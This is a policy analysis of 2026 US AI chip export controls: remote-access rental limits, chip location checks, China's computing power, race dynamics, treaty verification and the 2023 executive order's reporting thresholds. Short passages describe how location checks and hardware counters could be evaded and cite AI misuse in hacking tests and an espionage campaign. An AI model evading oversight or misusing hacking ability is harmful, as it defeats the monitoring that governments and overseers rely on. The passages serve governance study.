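BIS published an interim final rule on remote access, effective 19 November 2026. In its announcement, the agency described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual admission that other parts of the government had pushed Commerce to act.

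Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual scores for total processing performance. The H100's score is 15,832, so the conversion runs as follows:

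- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96
- 757 H100s have a combined TPP of 11,984,824, which is under the threshold
- 758 H100s have a combined TPP of 12,000,656, which is over it

H100s usually come eight to a server, so 95 servers are enough. National Law Review gives the equivalents for newer chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
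| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold applies to the computing power the data centre provides to these companies, however large the centre is. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a licence. Officials will decide applications case by case.

BIS anticipated that operators might divide a large rental among several buildings, so it counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if only software connects them. Holland & Knight report that BIS also covers rentals to a company from outside the embargoed group of countries if that company trains models for a Chinese company or supplies it with them.

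Suppliers must find out who a data centre's clients are by obtaining its records of checks on them, including whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that later starts renting out computing power above the threshold needs permission for the change of use, even if it had no part in importing the chips, according to National Law Review (2026).

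The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the chips, their quantity and their destination. The exemption does not cover the rental control. For example, Microsoft can import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one if it plans to rent 758 H100s there to Alibaba. Under separate terms for the United Arab Emirates, licence applications for most buyers are presumed to be approved, and certain approved buyers need no licence.

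Data centres that were already renting above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The public can comment until 19 January.

### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

BIS also announced that some of these rentals had been illegal since 2023, when a rule restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads this to include cases where such a company directly or indirectly bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. It advises companies that violated the rule to report themselves.

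This is hard to reconcile with what BIS wrote in the 2023 revision, where it told a commenter that it was still considering what to do about remote access. A company that relied on that statement, and on the earlier advice about computing services, would have a strong complaint if officials punished it now.

The new threshold has a firmer legal basis, because BIS regularly sets conditions on how foreign buyers use American goods. That basis is weakest for chips that a data centre already owns. BIS calls a change from a permitted to a prohibited use a "transfer", although the chips stay in the same rack and belong to the same company. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 export control act clearly allows this, and notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access.

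### Rentals the rule still allows

A Chinese developer can still rent up to 757 H100s at one data centre without triggering the new licence requirement. The main training of DeepSeek's V3, a model from late 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s. With 757 chips, the same job would take about five months (2,800,000 ÷ 757 ÷ 24 = 154 days). The largest models now take far more chip time, so the threshold obstructs frontier training, but it leaves room for smaller models and many experiments.

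Law firms' summaries leave it unclear whether the limit on computing power applies to each of a data centre's Chinese customers or to all of them combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends keeping a total for each customer group, while WilmerHale describes the limit as applying to computing power for "companies". The difference matters a great deal to an operator with ten Chinese clients using 100 chips each, which would count either 100 chips per client or 1,000 in total.

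A developer could also rent computing power from several unrelated operators, staying below the threshold with each. Training one model across all of them would require connecting the sites, which might make them count as linked. A finished model could run without that connection, because each site can hold its own copy and serve different users.

According to National Law Review, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because chips installed there have not left the country. The rule also has an exception for computing power used only to recommend products or content, which helps data centres that serve retailers and social media companies. But Katten points out that, according to BIS's introduction to the rule, the operators of those data centres will still need licences after 90 days. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that BIS has not explained how it will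 judge applications, or what happens to a data centre that applies in time and gets no licence.

Enforcement will depend heavily on paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The new limit is one-thirteenth of that size. Satellite images also cannot show who a data centre's customers are.

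### How signal delay can locate a chip

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the answer, and the server measures the time that this took:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away by fibre (200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2). Even at the full speed of light, the limit would be 750 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. A 5-millisecond reply therefore shows that the chip is not on Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese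 mainland.

The test can prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away, because a slow response may mean that the chip is in China or just that it is on a congested network in Malaysia. Using several servers in different places narrows down the area, but usually only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is not much help near a border. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, who set out the method for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2024, thought that existing chips such as the H100 could support it with a software update.

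Someone with enough skill and physical access might evade a location check by extracting the chip's key and using it to reply from somewhere else, or by tampering with the software that handles the check. Keeping the chip offline, so that it never replies, is simpler. Location checks therefore work only if the seller or the government follows up on missing replies. They also cannot show who is using a chip, so one that a Malaysian data centre rents to a Chinese developer would still pass.

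For new chips, the check could be combined with tracking from the factory through packaging to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking would keep working even if dangerous systems came to need far fewer chips, whereas searching for hidden clusters would not. This is a good argument for tracking chips before they go missing, though tracking from the factory would do little about the millions already sold.

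### Three bills on chips and remote access

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. The House committee text of March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) gives the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". It could be software, hardware or periodic inspections and inventories at the buyer's site, so the department could comply without adopting signal-delay checks. Within the same year, Commerce would also have to require reports of chips whose location the mechanism fails to confirm, including cases of tampering.

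Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, because the department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to impose them, if it chose to. Rehman, a campaigner for a pause in AI development who claims no legal expertise, objects to these deadlines, some of which were shorter in the May 2025 version. She also argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a company expecting a visit can move the evidence. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case supports this argument.

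Nvidia and other members of an industry group had argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia also warned in 2025 that building backdoors or remote off-switches into chips would give hackers a way in. A location check needs neither, but Chinese buyers may not believe an American company that tells them so. Eastland reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. This makes it hard for Nvidia to keep arguing that tracking is impractical, although software for cooperative customers is much easier to build than a system that can withstand smugglers.

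The Remote Access Security Act would settle the doubt about BIS's authority by extending the 2018 export control act to the remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the Senate has not passed it. Congressional leaders did not include it among the bills they cleared for the annual defence package in early December.

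The AI OVERWATCH Act, which they did clear, contains its own provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. These could give the November rule some of the legal support it lacks. The other two bills in the package are the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December.

Reports differ on the AI OVERWATCH Act's main provision, a ban on selling advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, while Eastland describes a ban on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. They may have used different drafts. An 18-month ban starting in December 2026 could end in June 2028, when an administration might treat Blackwell as it now treats the H200, as an older chip that it is willing to license. A permanent ban would take that decision away from the president. In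 either case, if the ban covers only Blackwell and more advanced chips, H200 sales could continue under the January 2026 rule.

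## Whether the chip controls work, and whether they lower catastrophic risk

The chip controls are one reason Chinese developers have far less computing power than their American rivals. The effect on their models is smaller. In late 2026 the best Chinese systems trailed the American leaders by roughly half a year. Whether that delay makes a catastrophe less likely depends on what American developers and the two governments do with the time.

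### How much computing power China has

China publishes no count of its AI chips, so researchers add up estimates of imports, domestic production, smuggling and rentals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' holdings at just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. That figure appears to exclude smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 per cent of the world total. Including them would bring China's share to around 8 per cent.

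The smuggling figure has a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers used two methods to estimate it. In the first, they listed every alleged diversion they could find, mostly from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. In the second, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by what each might sell in a year. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, are reassuringly close, but the first depends on a guess that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade.

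Rented chips are even harder to count. In November 2026 ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put them at about a fifth of China's total. Its analysts had estimated more than a third in April. Frontier training needs large clusters, and counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips raises the rented share to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Nearly all the foreign capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia.

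The Institute for Progress puts China's total computing power for 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about a million rented, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an account of the study on the Russian trade site ServerNews. The shares ChinaTalk reports imply a total closer to 6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* treats this uncertainty as a reason to require cloud companies to identify their customers.

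The future effect of the controls depends on enforcement and on Chinese chipmaking. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies rent chips through big American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the United States stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

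| American advantage | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter policy | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By 2030, the stricter policy with fast Chinese growth gives the same advantage as the looser policy with slow growth. In the long run, the controls on machines and memory may therefore matter as much as the rules on who can buy or rent Nvidia's chips.

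### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result on deliberately generous assumptions, with Huawei making 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output would still fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's is growing faster. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 per cent of American production.

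High-bandwidth memory seems to be the tightest limit. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026. Huawei's AI processors needed at most 20,000 a month. SMIC could therefore make many more processors than Huawei could get memory for. Epoch AI also identifies memory as the main bottleneck. CFR says the equipment controls have kept SMIC at the 7-nanometre generation.

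This is the clearest evidence that a particular control is working, because the shortage is in products that the United States and its allies restrict. The shortage may not last. The blog AI Central reports that SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, and Huawei says its next training chip will arrive in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

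### How far behind the models are

The Institute for Progress found that the United States had about 16 times China's computing power for training, but that Chinese models were only 6.5 months behind. It attributed much of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Without distillation, the US lead would be about 13 months, according to Heffernan (2026), *United States vs China*, a second-hand summary on a trading website.

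Judging by these numbers, extra chips add little time to the American lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three months. If strict enforcement doubled the American advantage in 2027, as Rhodium Group estimates, it might add three months to the lead, and distillation could halve that gain. The calculation is crude because the two groups measure computing power differently.

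Estimates of the lag vary with the test and the date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models in November 2026 on an Epoch AI index of hacking ability. The best model with published weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that summer that the lag of open-weight models was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

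The sharpest disagreement arose when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 beat every American model on a popular ranking for building web pages. Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China was only weeks behind the United States.

A week after the release, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability. One part measured how far a model could get towards exploiting each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 for the previous best open-weight model. The other part used a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20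 hours to get through.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws on which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have got weaker results from them. The overall cyber score also rests on one benchmark. Even so, Kimi K3 was much further behind on cyber tasks than on web pages, and hacking is closer to the harms that governments fear. It still completed an attack once, and its own safeguards did not prevent the attempt. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days, and no government could withdraw them after that.

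By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might grow to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. A recent change in the index's method explains part of the difference.

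### DeepSeek as a test case

In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It scored within five points of the best American models on the Arena ranking, where those models scored well over 1,000. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, whose final training run cost only about $5.6 million at market rates for renting chips. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

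Opponents concluded that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Supporters answered that DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 revision, so the model showed a flaw in the first rule. They added that the reported $5.6 million training cost left out the chips and earlier experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

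Later evidence about chips favours supporters of the controls. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei processors, run into persistent faults and gone back to Nvidia. DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for some of the training of V4, its 2026 model, but Huawei never specified which stage, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equal to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. If Will DePue is right, DeepSeek also used Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

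Opponents of the controls were right that a shortage of chips would not keep a good team from producing a strong model. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Singh reports that DeepSeek now plans to train V5 in 2027, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950. If V5 kept up with the leading American models, that would be strong evidence that the controls are becoming less effective.

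### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Chinese companies were never fully cut off. They bought the A800, H800 and H20 while each was legal, and made up part of the shortfall through smuggling, renting and the dies Huawei got from TSMC. From 2025 the Chinese government also discouraged companies from buying American chips. A shortage of these chips in a Chinese data centre in 2026 could therefore result from either government's policies.

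Spending is another explanation for the American lead in computing power. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's. That is 7.5 times as much, close to the gap in computing power that Rhodium Group expects in 2027. The United States would probably have a large lead even without controls. But Chinese companies, which asked for 3.4 million chips in six months, might have spent much more if they could have bought the chips they wanted.

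No similar country was free of the controls, so researchers have to model what China would have done without them. ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power blocked by the November 2026 rule would put the country's supply for frontier training a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would require blocking about half of the rented computing power, but the rule's exception for recommendation systems could let much of that rental continue. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

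Early reports of delays need the same caution. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* says sources told Reuters on 26 November that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, planned for release that month, was late. The rule was then a week old, and data centres already renting to Chinese companies had until February to get a licence, though some suppliers had pulled back earlier, including Oracle, which cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. American companies were also blocking distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, expects that to hurt minor updates first and the loss of rented chips to hurt the next generation of models.

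The controls have probably delayed the best Chinese models by some months. They have probably done more to limit how many people and companies can use those models, since every user takes up chip time.

### Whether a lead buys safety

The main safety argument for the controls, made by Dario Amodei, is that they give American developers time to be careful. He wrote in September 2026 that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, or projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Developers could do a lot of testing in that time, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the draft treaty, thinks that making superhuman AI safe could take decades.

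Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of such a race in 2013, *Racing to the Precipice*. Each developer chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1, and care slows it down. The winner's care is also the probability of avoiding disaster. Enmity, on the same scale, measures how much a developer would mind if its rival won safely: at 0 it would not mind at all, and at 1 it would mind as much as a disaster. If everyone knows who is ahead and by how much, the leader chooses:

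Care = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's level of care is 0.4. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises care to 0.8. But if the measures that double the lead also raise enmity to 1, care stays at 0.4. Supporters of chip controls stress their effect on the lead, while critics stress their effect on enmity.

In this model, the lead that matters is a developer's lead over its nearest rival, which for an American developer is another American developer. On the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI, Google and Meta all rank between Anthropic and the best Chinese company. Export controls don't affect competition among these American companies. The controls could help only if American companies slowed down together, either by agreement or because a law required it.

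Another difficulty is political, because a government won't use its lead unless it believes it has one. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. She argues that Americans kept saying China was catching up, even while tests showed it months behind, because they counted advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power cannot make up for missing chips.

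The reaction to Kimi K3 supports her. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said it showed that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with too much regulation. Although one could argue that he couldn't have said this if the American lead had been larger, the controls had been in force for almost four years by then, and no federal law had used the time they gained to make American developers slow down.

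### Fewer hands on dangerous models

Slower Chinese progress has a more direct benefit when Chinese companies publish their models' weights, even if no one in America slows down. Once the weights are public, a criminal group can run the model on its own hardware and remove the safeguards. If the controls delay such a model by six months, software companies have six more months to use the best closed models to find and fix the flaws that criminals could use it to exploit.

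Delaying Chinese models lowers catastrophic risk, but only to a limited extent. The Chinese state group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Anthropic's agent, so stopping Chinese models would not have prevented it. American companies also publish model weights. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-120B with slightly more computing power than DeepSeek used for R1. A delay helps only against dangers that defenders can remove in the meantime. They can repair a software flaw in weeks, but six months is a short time to prepare for a new pathogen.

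### Racing, trust and a separate supply chain

Critics argue that the controls make the race more intense. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's government and industry cared more about efficiency, wide adoption and putting AI into machines than about reaching human-level AI first. If he is right, American policy may assume a single short race where China sees several slower ones. But he gave the shortage of chips as one reason for these priorities, so the controls may themselves have turned Chinese companies away from pursuing the most advanced AI.

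The controls have given China more reason to make its own chips. After the November rule, analysts told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that tighter supply would speed the move to domestic processors. But China had already set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and the Institute for Progress expects Beijing to keep supporting the industry whatever the United States sells. So the controls probably accelerated an existing policy, while the limits on machines and memory slowed its results.

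Supporters also hope that China's need for chips will give the United States leverage in a later agreement on AI. The trade dispute of late 2025 is a discouraging precedent. In September the United States extended its Entity List to companies majority-owned by listed firms. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In November each side suspended its measure for a year, so the United States used its leverage to secure minerals rather than an agreement on AI.

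American rules on satellite exports show how a control can backfire. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996, investigators found that American companies had helped Chinese engineers work out what went wrong. Congress responded in 1998 by putting commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. European manufacturers then built satellites without American parts, which China could launch on its own rockets. The American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60 per cent in the late 1990s to about 40 per cent in the mid-2000s, though a slump in telecommunications also hurt sales. China later built its own navigation system and space station. Congress allowed most of the controls to be relaxed in 2013, but kept them for China.

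AI chips differ from satellites in that no European company sells a substitute for Nvidia's best products. Chipmaking machines are a closer parallel, which is why American officials have worked hard to get the Dutch and the Japanese to join the controls. The satellite case supports the critics on trust. The United States and China now run separate space programmes with little cooperation, and two separate chip industries would be much harder to monitor than one.

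On this evidence, the controls probably reduce the risk of misuse a little by delaying powerful open models. They could either raise or lower the risk of losing control of AI, and the direction will stay uncertain as long as American developers are free to use their lead to develop AI faster.

### Chips as the basis for an international limit

Some researchers want to use the same supply chain to check that every country, including the United States, keeps to an agreed limit. The most detailed proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek's R1 would already be over the 10^24 limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored building.

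Sixteen chips is a low number for a reason. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that speed:

- 16 H100s: 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, which takes about five years to reach 10^24
- 10,000 H100s: 4 × 10^18 operations per second, which takes about three days

Satellites cannot reliably find data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, so a country could hide a cluster just below that size and use it to break the limit in less than a week.

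Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: stopping misuse in monitored buildings, making sure new chips go to those buildings, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the third task to fail first. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. Each year without tracking adds to the number of chips they would have to find then.

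Export controls make that search harder in one way, because smugglers destroy the sales records inspectors would need, a problem Barnett also raises. A Chinese company that declared its smuggled chips would give American prosecutors evidence against its suppliers, so a treaty would probably need an amnesty. Barnett adds that governments might stockpile chips if they expect a ban, and might refuse to let a rival inspect military data centres.

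Governments enforcing a treaty would also need to know what the chips are being used for. An export licence mostly controls who receives a chip and where, and American officials have few ways to check how it is used afterwards. Ansari assesses 20 technical methods that could help. Cloud companies can already tell training from other work by its use of power and network capacity, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests. But nobody has shown that this works when an operator is trying to disguise the training.

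A counter inside the chip would provide better evidence. One design scatters 10,000 small security circuits across the processor, and each stops working when it has used up its allowance of operations. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed case, which is easier to protect, but an attacker would have to defeat only that processor. The H100 already has performance counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an operator could tamper with them. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip will withstand a determined state forever.

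A chip treaty would require China's consent, which export controls do not. China would have to open its data centres and Huawei's production to inspection, and the United States would have to accept the same for Nvidia, Google and its own armed forces. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for inspections. A chip treaty could offer access to Nvidia's processors, though this will be worth less as Huawei improves.

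Ansari cites an estimate that built-in counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. If work began in early 2027, they would become useful between mid-2032 and early 2035. The draft treaty would therefore start with human inspectors inside the data centres.

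## The 2023 US executive order and its reporting threshold

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. While export controls apply to chips and models that leave the United States or reach foreigners, the order put binding duties on companies developing powerful AI at home. They had to tell the government what they were training and the results of their safety tests. President Trump repealed the order less than fifteen months later, but state legislators have since adopted its reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

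### What companies had to report

The order's main duties concerned the "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The third is loss of control, which BIS never gave as a reason for the chip controls. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

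A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to keep the Commerce Department informed about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

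The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had never tested for self-replication therefore had nothing to report on it. The order also gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release.

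Owners of large computing clusters had to report where they were and how much computing power they had. The order set thresholds for all these duties until Commerce could define its own:

| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | more than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second at peak, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

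### The threshold in chips and dollars

In a large training run, an H100 manages about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. For a cluster of 25,000:

- 25,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 10^19 operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

A training run at the order's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rate implied by DeepSeek's published cost for V3. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Biden signed the order, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is about a fifth of the threshold, so the reporting rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

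The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. A hundred H100 chips would reach it in 29 days for about $140,000, which a university laboratory could afford. In 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale exceeded it about tenfold with ESM3, a model for designing proteins.

The order did not specify the bit length of the numbers for the cluster threshold, an omission BIS had avoided in its chip rules. Reaching 10^20 operations per second at peak speed takes about 100,000 H100s on 16-bit numbers and half as many on 8-bit numbers. By either count, the owner of the 25,000 chips in the example would not have had to report the cluster, although the developer using it would have had to report the model.

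### Why the order counted operations

Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but a developer can estimate its training compute in advance. For most language models the rule of thumb is:

Operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13). The developer can calculate this from the planned model size and amount of data, and so can notify officials before training starts.

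Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as an initial filter, to pick out models for a closer look. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos's *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise defends compute as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems early. Such a filter can tolerate false alarms, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork. Dangerous models that stay below the threshold are more worrying, and this can happen in several ways.

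As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold covers a smaller share of dangerous models. Ansari quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Developers can also build on earlier models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and enlarging a model after training it. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to Ansari. Distillation also saves compute. The order did not say whether to count the operations used to train the earlier model. A regulator could require developers to include them, but a company that distils a competitor's model may not know the number.

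The third weakness, which became obvious only after the order, is that the threshold does not count the compute a model uses while running. A model can do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many answers and keeps the best. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that OpenAI's deep research system might already outperform a model trained with 10^26 operations while staying below that threshold. *Beyond Training* estimates that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute while running. It also found that none of the threshold rules it compared attached any duty to that additional compute.

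Counting the computation a model uses to reason would be difficult, since nobody knows before release how long users will let it run. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would have covered DeepSeek's R1. Users must pay for the extra reasoning on every task, so this weakness in the threshold matters more for states and rich companies than for ordinary criminals, at least until running the models becomes cheaper.

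### The survey and the unfinished rule

Commerce began collecting reports without waiting for a new regulation. In January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described a survey that would require companies to tell the department whenever they trained a new large language model and to share the safety data, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government*. A White House fact sheet archived by The American Presidency Project says Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel such reports. The act restricts publication of confidential answers, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies disclosed or whether officials acted on it.

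On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent system in its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and BIS would then send them questions (Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*). BIS kept the 10^26 threshold but raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. It left out the separate threshold for biological models, although these were the most likely to fall below the general one.

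The public had until 11 October to comment. BIS had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January, and it never issued one.

### A wartime statute

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry to meet national defence needs. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that Biden stretched it into a general power to regulate AI. It says earlier presidents had used the act for shortages of physical goods and production crises. Biden's order was mainly about whether AI was safe, and no company was failing to supply the government with AI in 2023.

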